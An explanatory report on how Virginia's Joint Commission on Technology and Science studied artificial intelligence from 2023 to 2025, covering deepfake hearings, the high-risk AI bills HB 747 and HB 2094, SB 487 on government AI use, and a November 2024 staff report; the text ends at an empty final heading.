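# Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science and its study of artificial intelligence, 2023–2025

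## What the commission is and how AI came before it, 2023 to spring 2024

The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) is a permanent agency of the Virginia General Assembly, the state's legislature. Its members are legislators who study technology and science and advise their colleagues on them. They did not choose to study artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. By the summer of 2024, the commission had six AI bills to consider, a legal duty to report on how public bodies use AI, and a four-member subcommittee for the work.

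### Powers and members

JCOTS dates from 1997. Under the Code of Virginia's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science* chapter, it has twelve members. The Speaker of the House of Delegates appoints seven delegates, and the Senate Committee on Rules appoints five senators. The Virginia General Assembly's *Interim Studies & Commission Listings* show no seats for private citizens, but outside experts can testify or sit without pay on an advisory committee. Five members make a quorum. Delegate Cliff Hayes chaired the commission in 2023 and 2024, and the members elected Senator Adam Ebbin vice-chair in May 2024.

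The commission may evaluate existing and proposed laws, investigate subjects that the Assembly requests or the commission chooses, and make recommendations to the Assembly and the governor. State agencies must help the commission when it asks. The commission cannot write binding rules, fine anyone or pass a law. *Article IV. Legislature* of the Constitution of Virginia reserves lawmaking to the General Assembly, which can act only by bill. A committee in each house must consider and report the bill, and each house must then pass it on a recorded vote. JCOTS members can vote in their own chambers for a bill the commission has endorsed, but they are twelve of the 140 legislators.

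### How a bill reaches the commission

The Assembly's regular session begins every January and lasts 60 days in even-numbered years and 30 days in odd-numbered years, though legislators usually extend the shorter session to 46. In an even year, a committee can carry a bill over instead of passing or killing it. The committee drops the bill for that session and reconsiders it at the next one under the same number, according to the *Glossary of Legislative Terms* from Virginia LIS, the legislature's information system. Bills can be carried over only from an even year to the following odd year, because the constitution allows continuity between sessions only within one term of the House of Delegates, and delegates serve for two years.

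A resolution introduced on the first day of the even-year session sets a deadline, and a carried-over bill fails if the committee has not reported it by then, according to Virginia LIS's *Session Statistics*. Legislators still carry over many bills. In 2026 they introduced 2,366 bills and carried over 433, partly because of money, as Lee (2026) reported for a student news service at Virginia Commonwealth University.

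A bill that a committee has carried over does not go to JCOTS automatically. The Assembly can pass an act ordering a study, a committee can refer a bill, or a member can request a study. In 2022, the Senate's finance committee referred a bill on treating brain injury and post-traumatic stress in the military, according to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's annual report for that year. The commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for 6 May records that Hayes requested a study of a bill on addictive social media feeds, which a House committee had carried over that winter.

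JCOTS does this work in the interim, the months between sessions. In *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026), Kira Allmann, the commission's chief policy analyst, says that when a failed bill comes to the commission, the legislator who introduced it (its patron) usually wants to see a wider set of options before trying again. The staff can suggest approaches that differ from the old bill's, but a legislator still has to put any suggestion into a bill and get it through both houses.

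### Deepfakes on the agenda in 2023

The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) met four times in 2023. In June its members agreed to study ransomware, children's data, technology for reducing health disparities, and unwanted sales calls and texts, according to its *2023 Final Report*. Although AI wasn't one of these topics, it came up under the heading of content authenticity, meaning how people can tell whether a photograph, video or recording is what it appears to be.

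Three speakers addressed this on 21 August: Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells tools for authenticating images; Lindsay Gorman of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund; and Julie Babayan of the software company Adobe. All three favoured some form of provenance data, information attached to a digital file that records where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. Ibrahim and Gorman pointed to an open standard for such records from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Babayan presented Adobe's own version and its new model for generating images from text.

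Gorman also suggested building deepfake detectors into online platforms. A detector looks for signs of manipulation in a file, even if the file carries no provenance data. Provenance data helps only with files whose makers chose to attach it, and someone who fakes a politician's voice has little reason to attach an honest label. It is therefore better at showing that genuine material is genuine than at catching fakes. It can show a file's origin and edits, but a staged photograph can have an accurate history, so the annual report goes too far in saying that Adobe's technology can "prove what is true". Truepic and Adobe also had a commercial interest in the remedy they recommended.

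Ebbin asked whether other countries were ahead of the United States in discouraging deepfakes, and Gorman and Ibrahim said they were. According to the annual report, they cited the European Parliament, which had recently passed legislation touching on watermarks, and China, which supposedly did not allow companies to use AI technologies at all. The statement about China is wrong. Chinese companies were developing and selling AI systems at the time, under regulation. Rules in force since January 2023 required labels on synthetic media that could mislead the public, which was much closer to what the commission was discussing than a ban. Further rules for generative AI services had taken effect on 15 August, six days before the meeting. The European Parliament had adopted only a negotiating position on the EU's AI Act, in June 2023, and the act did not become law until 2024.

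At Ebbin's direction, the commission's lawyers brought a list of drafting questions to the 18 October meeting. On campaign advertising, legislators would have to define a deepfake and decide whether a law should cover depictions of candidates only or of other people too. They would also have to decide what an advertiser must disclose and how, whether the law should reach beyond video, and whether the penalties should match those for other campaign-advertising violations. On consumer protection, the main choice was whether to treat a deceptive deepfake as a crime or as a consumer-protection violation. The staff also raised the more modest option of having existing enforcement agencies add deepfakes to what they already watch for.

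Ebbin then asked the members whether the state should act in advance to stop people manipulating voices and likenesses, wait until after an incident, or discuss ways to forbid the practice. Senator David Marsden asked whether Adobe's technology could tell a deepfake from an ordinary edited picture. Delegate Anne Ferrell Tata asked about identity theft and what other states were doing. The members told the lawyers to research the subject further but made no recommendations. About three months later, before the New Hampshire presidential primary, robocalls using an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote.

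### The bills of 2024

Virginia legislators considered about two dozen AI measures in the 2024 session, according to Royal Examiner's *States Rush to Combat AI Threat to Elections* (2024), but put off decisions on many of them. On a tied vote, a House subcommittee killed a bill against sexually graphic AI images of people who had not consented, citing a need for more research, Cardinal News' *Lawmakers punt deepfake bills to next session amid growing concern* (2024) reported. Two other deepfake bills, HB 697 from Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado and a similar one from Ebbin, were carried over to 2025. Maldonado, a former technology lawyer, argued that people who misuse synthetic media have often already broken laws on libel, slander or fraud. Her bill therefore added penalties to existing parts of the state code instead of creating a separate deepfake law. The staff had asked in October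 whether to treat such misuse as a crime or a consumer violation, and her bill treated it as a crime.

House Bill (HB) 697 was one of five bills that the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) took up for study alongside Senate Bill (SB) 487, the study act that the governor signed in April. The commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for the AI Subcommittee's first session, on 17 July, briefly describes each bill.

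| Bill and patron | Main proposal | Position by spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HB 747, Maldonado | Duties for businesses that develop or use high-risk AI | Carried over to 2025 |
| HB 697, Maldonado | Defamation law to cover synthetic media; a separate offence for using such media in fraud | Carried over to 2025 |
| SB 164, Senator Bryce Reeves | No sale or distribution of AI-made likenesses or voices of real people without disclosure | Carried over to 2025 |
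| HB 249, Delegate Jackie Hope Glass | State policy and training standards for police use of generative AI and machine learning | Left in committee |
| HB 251, Glass | A state framework for police surveillance technology, including licence-plate readers | Left in committee |

A Senate committee voted 15 to 0 to carry SB 164 over, according to *VA SB164* (2024), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan. The two Glass bills had formally died. A subcommittee recommended carrying HB 249 over, but the full committee never did so, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB249* (2024). LegiScan's *VA HB251* (2024) shows that HB 251 died in the same committee on the same day, 13 February. JCOTS could still study both bills, because its power to investigate a subject does not depend on a live bill.

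HB 747 had the widest scope, and the commission used its terms throughout its later work. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024) reproduces the version that the House committee carried over. Suppose a property company buys software that scores rental applicants and rejects everyone below a certain score. Under that version of the bill, each rejection is a *consequential decision* because it has a material effect on someone's access to housing. The definition also covers credit, criminal justice, education, employment, health care and insurance. The software is a *high-risk AI system*, meaning one specifically intended to make such a decision autonomously or to be a controlling factor in it. The firm that built the software is the *developer*, and the property company is the *deployer*.

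If the software gives low scores to people from certain zip codes, and those zip codes closely track race, the refusals might amount to *algorithmic discrimination*. In this bill, the term meant discrimination that state or federal law already prohibits and that was a reasonably foreseeable result of using the system. To catch such problems, the deployer would have to write an *impact assessment* (a review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards) before first using the software and again after each significant update. It would also need a risk management programme at least as strict as a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

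The bill exempted narrow procedural tasks, so its requirements would not apply to a program that only checked whether the rental forms were complete. It is less clear whether they would apply if an employee looked at the score and then signed the refusal, because the company could argue that the score was not the controlling factor. The bill was also unclear about job applicants, because it listed employment among the consequential decisions but excluded anyone acting in an employment context from its definition of a consumer.

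### The mandate to study government AI

SB 487, from Senator Lashrecse Aird, dealt with government instead of business. When Governor Glenn Youngkin signed it on 8 April 2024, it only ordered a study; the draft rules for public bodies came later that year. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 678* (2024) required JCOTS to examine proper policies for how public bodies (state or local agencies, boards or institutions) buy, deploy and keep checking AI systems. JCOTS also had to study how to ensure that the systems cause no unlawful discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, the legal term for when a practice that looks neutral falls harder on one group. Finally, it had to consider requiring public bodies to assess a system's likely impact and to continue assessing it.

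Another question was whether Virginia should have a separate Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise the Assembly, and if so, who should sit on it and what it should do. Legislators had already incorporated SB 621, a bill for a commission to advise the governor on AI, into SB 487. JCOTS had until 1 December 2024 to report to the chairs of four committees, the ones responsible for spending and for technology in each house.

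The act called for an analysis of how public bodies use AI, but nearly all its specific questions were about rules and institutions. It did not require JCOTS to count the systems in use or determine whether any had discriminated against anyone. The mandate also did not cover private companies or deepfakes.

Senator Suhas Subramanyam, who had sat on JCOTS as a delegate the year before, proposed a broader study in Senate Joint Resolution 14, or SJR 14 (LegiScan, *Senate Joint Resolution No. 14*, 2024). It would have directed the commission to evaluate the risks and opportunities of AI for the whole state, including deepfakes, misinformation, data privacy, discrimination and better government services. (The Royal Examiner article assigns this study to the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, but the resolution names JCOTS.) On 7 February the Senate's finance committee voted 15 to 0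 to carry the resolution over, and LegiScan's *VA SJR14* (2024) shows no action after that.

Losing SJR 14 probably did little to limit the subjects JCOTS could study. It could choose its own topics, and HB 747, HB 697 and SB 164 put business use and deepfakes on its work plan anyway. But it had no instruction to consider these subjects together, and it worked bill by bill. The AI Subcommittee's four members were Tata and three legislators who had each introduced an AI bill that session, Ebbin, Aird and Maldonado.

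### Staff and science fellows

For more than 20 years JCOTS had relied on the Division of Legislative Services, which provides lawyers and researchers to the whole legislature. Hayes's HB 1199 ended that arrangement and let the commission hire its own executive director and other employees, within the budget the Assembly gave it. The House passed the bill 68 to 31 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to VPAP's *HB1199* (2024). Youngkin signed it on the same day as SB 487, and it took effect on 1 July.

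Hiring took up much of the time available for the AI study. According to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024), Jodi Kuhn was chosen as executive director in September and Allmann arrived in November, weeks before the 1 December deadline. In November the members also backed a budget request for two more positions. Allmann told Hendrix in September 2026 that she and Kuhn were still the only full-time staff.

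Two doctoral students filled part of the gap in the summer of 2024. Yasasi Abeysinghe of Old Dominion University worked for JCOTS, and Gates Palissery of Virginia Tech worked for Aird's office. Both came through the Commonwealth of Virginia Engineering and Science (COVES) fellowship, a 12-week programme run by the Virginia Academy of Science, Engineering, and Medicine to train scientists and engineers as policy advisers. On 17 July they introduced the members to AI. According to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for the full commission, Palissery explained step by step how a chatbot such as ChatGPT is trained, and Abeysinghe went through the main types of AI.

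At the subcommittee's session later that day, Palissery compared definitions of AI from NIST, the European Union and the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which sets AI rules for the state's executive agencies. The members discussed adopting the EU's definition. A law can miss some AI systems if its definition is too narrow, or cover ordinary software if the definition is too broad. Palissery, then still a doctoral candidate in translational biology, medicine and health, stayed on as a consultant after the fellowship and wrote the report that SB 487 required.

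## The 2024 hearings on high-risk AI

The AI Subcommittee met four times between July and October 2024 and spent most of that time on two bills. HB 747, which covered businesses, was already a complete text with duties, exemptions and fines. SB 487, which covered public bodies, had originally contained rules, but the Assembly reduced it to a study, so Aird had to draft the rules again.

### The business bill

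The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), in the version the House committee carried over, barred a developer from supplying a high-risk AI system without telling the deployer its intended uses and known limitations, including foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer also had to explain how it had evaluated the system, what it had done to reduce those risks, and how a person could monitor the system in use. It had to provide whatever the deployer reasonably needed for an impact assessment, except trade secrets.

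A deployer had to write that assessment, run a risk management programme, and tell each person affected, by the time of the decision, that it was using high-risk AI and for what purpose. A rejected tenant would therefore learn that software had played a part, but not why it had produced a low score.

The bill would also have exempted a dozen kinds of activity, including providing a product that a consumer had specifically requested. A lender might have tried to rely on that exemption, since every applicant asks for a loan, but the lender would have had to prove that the exemption applied.

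The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), as Maldonado introduced it in January, also required developers of generative AI to assess the harm their systems might do before offering them to Virginians. The House committee had already removed those duties. It had also made another part of the bill stricter, at least on its face, by requiring deployers to avoid any risk of foreseeable discrimination rather than to use "reasonable care" to avoid it.

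Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. A court could fine a violator up to $1,000 for each violation, or from $1,000 to $10,000 if the violation was wilful, and add legal costs. If a court treated every decision made with an unassessed system as a separate violation, a property company that had screened 500 tenants could be fined up to $500,000 without having acted wilfully.

The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *2024 Session Fiscal Impact Statement* (2024) estimated that the attorney general's office would need two attorneys, an investigator and a paralegal for this work, at about $559,708 a year. They would start in January 2026, six months before the deployers' duties would take effect. The estimate predates the committee's removal of the rules on generative AI, so it may be somewhat high for the narrower bill.

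Before JCOTS took up the bill, NAMIC (2024), a trade association for mutual insurance companies, asked a House subcommittee to exclude insurance from it. NAMIC argued that the bill would subject insurers to a second set of standards that conflicted with the insurance code and would undermine the insurance commissioner, but the House committee kept insurance in the bill.

### The government bill before it became a study

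Aird's original SB 487 would have required public bodies to assess the impact of any AI system before using it and to keep reassessing it afterward, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page *SB 487* (2024). A body that found unlawful discrimination, or a disparate impact on any group, would have had to stop using the system. Each body would have had to submit an annual report on its assessments and an inventory of its AI systems. The state's chief information officer would have written policies for all public bodies. A Senate substitute kept these duties and added a Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise the Assembly until July 2027.

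The duties applied to all AI, whatever its risk. Read literally, they would have required a county to assess even a spam filter based on machine learning and list it in the inventory. The Senate passed the substitute 39 to 0 in February 2024. The House replaced it with the study order and passed that 89 to 7, so the act that JCOTS received contained none of these duties.

### What the commission heard in July

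On 17 July, before the subcommittee's first session, the full commission heard from Ryan Harkins, Microsoft's senior director of public policy. According to the commission's annual report, he spoke about the danger of AI-generated misinformation, particularly in politics, and the need for transparency and accountability from AI developers and deployers. By then HB 747 no longer covered generative AI, so his main example fell outside the bill. The report includes no view from Microsoft on the duties of developers, which the company might have had to meet.

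Beth Waller and Patrick Austin of the law firm Woods Rogers spoke for the Council of Independent Colleges in Virginia. They surveyed AI law, including the EU's AI Act and its effect on Virginia companies that operate abroad, and Colorado's new law on high-risk AI, the first comprehensive one in any state. They also touched on legislation in Illinois, Wisconsin and Georgia, according to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's summary of the meeting. Woods Rogers' *Beth Waller and Patrick Austin Provide An Overview of AI Legal Framework* describes them as invited experts. The accounts of their presentation include no request on behalf of the colleges.

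### The comparison with other states

Palissery extended the comparison on 3 September, with three of the subcommittee's four members present. She used Colorado's SB 24-205 as the main parallel to HB 747, because both put documentation duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. She also cited Colorado's SB 22-113, which deals with facial recognition by public agencies, and Connecticut's SB 1103 and Maryland's SB 818, which require state agencies to inventory the AI they use. She suggested that Virginia could define high-risk AI much as Colorado had, and warned about systems that use zip codes as a proxy for race.

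She also argued for an opt-in rule on training data, requiring companies to get people's agreement before using their data to train future models. Under an opt-out rule, a company could use the data until someone objected. The opt-in rule went beyond HB 747, and the published accounts of the redrafted bills do not mention it, but *Artificial Intelligence* (Palissery, 2024) later listed it as an option for the Assembly.

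The members then discussed HB 747's fines. At the next meeting, Maldonado said that, unlike other states' laws, the bill had civil penalties as well as enforcement by the attorney general. She overstated the contrast with Colorado, where a violation of the AI law counts as a deceptive trade practice and can cost a company up to $20,000 under the state's consumer protection act.

On SB 487, Aird proposed a more comprehensive bill focused on state government instead of localities. She also pointed out that a new AI commission might duplicate the work of JCOTS. One argument for the commission was that, unlike JCOTS, it could have citizen members with expertise. The members considered whether such a body should also cover other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing, but made no recommendation.

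### Why the two bills stayed separate

The members also debated whether to write one comprehensive AI bill or several smaller ones. Ebbin told the staff to work with Aird and Maldonado on language combining SB 487 and HB 747 and to bring it to the next meeting, according to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's summary. At that meeting, on 16 September, Aird and Maldonado each presented a separate bill. Neither the summary nor the annual report explains why the bills were not combined.

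Separate bills for public bodies and businesses had practical advantages. Fines make less sense for a state agency than for a company, because one part of the government would be paying another. Aird was also moving towards a gradual start for public bodies, and a joint bill would have needed a different timetable for businesses. With two bills, the Assembly could pass one even if it rejected the other.

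The main advantage of merging the bills was a common set of definitions, but separate bills could also share definitions. On 16 September Maldonado said she wanted HB 747 to become a section of the state code that other sections could refer to, so that legislators would not have to repeat its language. *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model* (Waller and Austin, 2025) later presented the split between public and private bodies as a departure from the laws of Colorado, Utah, California and the EU.

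### The objections of September

Aird told the subcommittee on 16 September that her new draft differed greatly from earlier versions. It required impact assessments, continuous monitoring and procurement standards, but only for high-risk AI, and it exempted basic productivity tools. This dealt with the most obvious problem in the Senate's version, which would have applied the same rules to a spam filter as to a system that decides who receives benefits.

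Several stakeholders who would have to comply with the bill objected that they could not easily tell when a software package contained AI, because vendors did not always disclose it. Others said it was difficult to track AI across hundreds of software systems and burdensome to keep inventories. Limiting the bill to high-risk AI would reduce the number of systems that a public body had to assess, but the body would still have to look through its software to find them.

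Bob Osmond, the state's chief information officer and head of VITA, was more comfortable with the approach. He said executive agencies already registered their AI on a one-page application under Executive Order 30, which Youngkin had signed in January to set standards for the state's use of AI. Osmond supported sorting systems by risk but acknowledged a shortage of AI experts.

He also said he knew of no executive agency that was developing high-risk AI. Agencies could still have been using high-risk systems they had bought, and most of SB 487's proposed rules concerned buying and using AI. His remark also did not cover local governments. And if vendors did not tell agencies about the AI in their products, the agencies could not have registered it with VITA.

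The Virginia Association of Counties (VACo) testified that the bill could centralise AI policy, limit local autonomy and raise compliance costs (*VACo Testifies and Submits Comments to Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, 2024). Two days later its executive director, Dean Lynch, wrote to Ebbin and Aird asking for a place for local governments on the draft's AI work group, state training and financial incentives, and freedom to use AI that was not high-risk without the heavier rules (VACo, 2024).

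Aird's draft already met the last of these requests in substance. The accounts of the October meeting record no promise of a seat on the work group, or of money or training. But by then Aird had decided to leave local governments out of the first phase, which made both of those requests less urgent.

### The redrafts

On 7 October Aird said that SB 487 would at first apply only to state-level public bodies, and to local governments later, once the state had a working framework. She presented this as a response to stakeholders, though on 3 September, before the counties testified, she had already proposed a focus on state government. A local government representative thanked the subcommittee for its willingness to work with localities. The delay spared local governments the cost for the time being, but the bill would not yet protect people from discrimination by AI that a county or city used.

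Aird also promised stronger provisions on data security and privacy, and explicit protection against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Waller and Austin's summary of both working drafts lists sexual orientation but not gender identity among the protected characteristics. But the list also includes any other classification that state or federal law protects, and Virginia's human rights law already covered gender identity.

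Their summary shows how far the drafts had moved from the HB 747 that the House committee carried over.

| Subject | HB 747, February 2024 | Working drafts of both bills |
|---|---|---|
| Test for high-risk AI | Makes a consequential decision or is a *controlling* factor in it | Makes a consequential decision or is a *substantial* factor in it |
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Developers, deployers and *integrators*, which build AI into other software |
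| What a person learns | That the deployer uses high-risk AI, and for what purpose | Also the reasons for an adverse decision, the AI's part in it and the data behind it |
| What a person can do | No right to correct data or appeal | Correct inaccurate data or appeal |
| Training data | No summary required | Developer summarises the types of data used |

The new test for high-risk AI made it harder for a company to avoid the rules by having an employee sign off on the software's score, because the score could still be a substantial factor in the decision even if it no longer controlled it. But the drafts kept an exemption for AI that performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment, and a company could argue that scoring applicants was only preparation for an employee's judgement.

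The rules for integrators came closest to addressing the complaint about vendors. For example, a software company that built another firm's scoring model into a program for landlords would have had to tell them which AI system the program contained, who had developed it, and whether the software company had adjusted the model with additional data. It would also have had to adopt a policy limiting how customers could use the system. The disclosure duty would not have produced a full inventory because it applied only to high-risk AI. According to Waller and Austin, neither Colorado's law nor the EU's AI Act has a separate category for integrators.

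The drafts included a *rebuttable presumption* for ordinary software, meaning that a court would accept that the software was not high-risk unless the other side proved otherwise. The presumption generally covered spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters and data storage. It also covered chatbots that answer questions, provided they had a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. A public body would not have to justify using a spreadsheet, but the attorney general could still challenge a company that used one to rank loan applicants.

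Maldonado proposed another rebuttable presumption on 7 October, to clarify the duty of care that developers owed under HB 747. Under Colorado's law, for example, if a developer has met the law's requirements, the court presumes that it took reasonable care to prevent discrimination unless the attorney general proves otherwise. The annual report also calls Maldonado's proposal an affirmative defence, which normally puts the burden of proof on the company instead. The burden of proof could decide a case in which nobody can establish why a system gave one group lower scores.

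She also promised a right to cure, which would give developers a limited chance to fix a problem before facing a penalty. This would soften the bill for developers that had made an honest mistake, since every violation could bring a separate fine. But fixing the system would not by itself help someone it had already harmed. A tenant who had lost an apartment because of a faulty score would have to rely on the right to appeal.

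External audits made the bill tougher. In the February version, deployers assessed their own systems, and the attorney general could demand to see an assessment only if it was relevant to an investigation. An outside auditor might find a problem before anyone complained. The cost of audits was in tension with Maldonado's assurance that the bill would not unduly burden small businesses. The annual report does not explain who would pay for the audits, how often they would occur or what qualifications an auditor would need.

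The insurers got no exemption. The working drafts still listed insurance among the consequential decisions, along with education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing and legal services. They no longer listed criminal justice, although on 7 October Maldonado had given law enforcement as an example of what her bill covered.

### Voices and police technology

The subcommittee also heard testimony on its other bills. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association described the danger of AI replicas of actors made without their permission, but asked members to consider which existing laws already prohibited them. Reeves said he had introduced SB 164 because friends who were recording artists feared that AI would copy their voices. By October his bill went beyond disclosure and treated an artist's voice as intellectual property, following a bill in Congress.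 Representatives of the music industry supported it, but another stakeholder thought it was too broad. Lawyers for the State Corporation Commission, which regulates businesses in Virginia, said the agency would have to create two new databases and wanted more specific guidance.

Glass asked for clear state policies on police use of AI and surveillance technology. Law enforcement representatives replied that they had limited resources and would find it hard to introduce AI responsibly. Neither of her bills was among the four on the subcommittee's agenda in October.

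### Who took part

On 3 September Ebbin had asked the staff to invite VITA, the Virginia Association of Counties and the Virginia Municipal League, which represents cities and towns. VITA and the association of counties appear in the record of the next meeting. The annual report does not name the league, though the league may have made one of the unattributed comments from local government. The subcommittee also planned to consult the attorney general's office about enforcement, but the report includes no testimony from that office on either bill.

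Members had also suggested inviting labour organisations and academics. The annual report's account of the hearings lists no labour organisation. Palissery was a doctoral candidate, and Waller and Austin had represented colleges in July, but the report lists no professor who testified on HB 747 or SB 487. It also lists no civil rights group and nobody who had been refused a job, a loan or a home by an automated system. Some may have submitted written comments, since the report mentions several without identifying who wrote them.

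HB 747's definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context, so labour organisations would have had good reason to examine it closely. The bills that went to the Assembly in January 2025 still contained the exclusion. Waller and Austin read it as removing employees from the legislation and thought it might make Virginia's approach more attractive to other states as a business-friendly model.

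## The November 2024 report and the bills of 2025

Palissery's report came out in November 2024 and made four recommendations, each worded as something the General Assembly "may wish to consider". Aird and Maldonado had been redrafting their bills for months by then. Palissery's September comparison of state laws probably influenced the bills more than the report did.

### The four recommendations

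One recommendation was to write VITA's AI policy into state law. Executive Order 30 had told VITA to set standards for the AI that executive agencies build, buy or already use, including AI embedded in other software. The order left education and law enforcement to separate guidelines and created a task force to advise agencies twice a year. VITA published its policy in June 2024, with six standards:

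- Agencies must document their models and have people check the results for bias. They may not use "black box" AI for approvals or decisions.
- An agency must show that AI will benefit citizens and is the best option after a comparison of costs and alternatives.
- It must register each use and get approval, which depends on fairness, human oversight, risks and cost.
- If AI plays a part in a decision, the agency must disclose how, and explain how to appeal.
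- It must vet outside suppliers for risks such as data breaches.
- It must use only the personal data it needs, and put confidential data only into private AI systems.

VITA can change this policy at any time. A statute would set a minimum that stayed in place when the policy changed, and Palissery wanted it to bind all public bodies. But the ban on black-box AI would have been hard to apply so widely. Elsewhere in the report, she writes that even developers do not understand how a machine-learning system picks the features it relies on. If so, the ban would keep most machine learning out of government decisions in every county and state agency. The report does not discuss this consequence.

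SB 487 had also called for a study of whether Virginia needed a separate AI commission. Palissery proposed an advisory committee of legislators, civilian experts and the state's chief information officer to follow the technology and suggest laws. Money was not a serious obstacle, since the state had estimated that paying the members of the commission in the Senate's version of SB 487 would cost $22,048 a year. Palissery did not address Aird's worry about duplicating JCOTS. JCOTS could also have set up such a committee itself. It reported that its members had voted on 6 November to create one for blockchain.

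Third, Palissery proposed regulating AI in both business and government according to risk. The law would exempt spell-checkers and spam filters but require human oversight of systems such as an algorithm that decides who receives public benefits. She suggested the NIST framework as a guide for the private sector and warned that software companies do not always disclose the AI in their products.

Palissery's last recommendation went beyond government AI, the subject of SB 487. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021 already requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. For other data, people can opt out of targeted advertising, sales of their data and profiling, but they may not know about this right or how to use it. She proposed requiring explicit consent before companies use data in these ways, which she said no state with a data privacy law yet required. The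 2021 act exempts banks, non-profits, universities and state government, so an opt-in rule would not apply to them unless legislators also removed the exemptions.

### The report as evidence

Most of the report consists of several pages of AI definitions and a survey of federal guidance, laws in Colorado, Maryland and Utah, and a Vermont task force. It contains no count of the AI systems that Virginia's public bodies use, although Osmond had told the subcommittee in September that executive agencies registered theirs with VITA. Legislators could not use the report to tell how many systems a law on public bodies would cover, or which agencies would have the most work to do.

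The report discusses one tool by name, the Virginia pretrial risk assessment, which courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Palissery writes that a recent validation study found no racially discriminatory outcomes. But the study used data from California, so it is weak evidence about the tool's effects in Virginia.

The technical introduction also wrongly describes deep learning as a more complex form of unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data. Deep learning uses models with many layers, which developers often train on labelled data. The report's own example, a skin cancer detector that learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours, depended on images that people had labelled as malignant or benign.

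Palissery also writes that generative AI "cannot use logic or reason through queries", and illustrates this with chatbot mistakes from social media. The claim was already doubtful in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released a model trained to work through problems step by step, and it is now plainly wrong. These errors barely affect the recommendations, which depend on what an AI system is used for, not how it works. The missing count matters more, because it left the cost and reach of the government bill unclear.

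### The endorsements of 3 December

The AI Subcommittee met again on 3 December 2024 and sent the new drafts of SB 487, SB 164 and HB 747 to the full commission. The commission voted on them the same day, along with HB 697, which the subcommittee had endorsed in concept in October. It endorsed SB 487 and SB 164 in full, and HB 747 and HB 697 in concept. According to a commission handout, a bill endorsed in full was finished, apart from changes to keep it consistent with other legislation, while a bill endorsed in concept was a draft that was still changing. Kuhn also presented the November report's recommendations, but the annual report records no vote on them.

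SB 164 had by then become the Digital Replication Right Act, Reeves's proposal to protect artists' voices. The subcommittee approved it unanimously.

HB 697 returned in 2025 as HB 2124. The subcommittee had endorsed it on the understanding that Maldonado would bring its definition of "synthetic digital content" into line with other bills. HB 2124 kept the earlier bill's provisions on defamation and fraud, and also let the person depicted sue. The Assembly approved the bill in February 2025 and sent it to Youngkin, according to *Victory in Virginia* (2025) by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that had testified for Maldonado's bills. Legislators sent two more of her bills, on provenance data and training data, to JCOTS for study. The training-data bill gave consumers an opt-out, not the opt-in Palissery had recommended.

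### From HB 747 to HB 2094

Maldonado filed the new version of HB 747 on 7 January 2025, five weeks after the endorsement. The bill changed again before it passed.

| Subject | HB 747, February 2024 | HB 2094 as introduced | HB 2094 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the decision | Makes it or is a controlling factor | Makes it or is a substantial factor | Makes it or is a substantial factor |
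| Effects covered | Access to housing, credit and so on | Approval or refusal, cost and terms | Approval or refusal |
| Who has duties | Developers, deployers | Also integrators and distributors | Developers, deployers |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Deployers must avoid foreseeable risks | Deployers must use reasonable care | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care |
| Reasons and appeal | None | After any adverse decision | Only if the decision used data from elsewhere |
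| Regulated insurers | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fine per violation | Up to $1,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if wilful | Same | Same |

The definitions left little difference between "substantial factor" and "controlling factor", although the first phrase sounds broader. In the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), as Maldonado introduced it, a substantial factor had to be the *principal basis* for a decision. An AI system's output was the principal basis only if no one reviewed it or no one gave it meaningful consideration. A company could not avoid the rules by having an employee click "reject" on every low score, but it probably could if the employee read the whole file and was free to overrule the score.

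The version that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), kept this test and narrowed the bill in other ways. It no longer covered the cost or terms of a service, so a bank that granted a loan could use AI to charge a higher interest rate without triggering the rules. It also dropped the requirements that integrators tell customers what AI their software contained and that distributors withdraw systems that broke the rules. Neither version included the external audits that Maldonado had promised in October.

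Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had a duty of care, and deployers had to assess a significant update before using it rather than within 90 days of its release. Deployers also had to keep the raw data from their evaluations for at least three years after they stopped using a system.

Insurers won the exemption that NAMIC had requested a year earlier, provided that a regulator already supervised them for unfair discrimination. Under the bill as introduced, a bank's existing regulation could substitute for the bill's requirements only if it was at least as strict and required regular audits for discrimination. Under the final text, any published guidance or regulation on high-risk AI from the bank's regulator was enough. The final text also exempted telehealth providers and many uses of AI by other health care providers.

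The final text kept the conflicting provisions on employment, so it remained unclear whether the bill protected job applicants. The law firm Ogletree thought the bill might cover hiring, because its list of consequential decisions included "access to employment".

Maldonado kept her promise of a right to cure. Before suing, the attorney general had to discuss with the company whether it could fix the violation, and could then give it 45 days to do so. A company that found a violation itself had a defence if it fixed it within 45 days, reported it, showed that it had reduced any harm, and otherwise complied with the act.

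### A landlord under the final text

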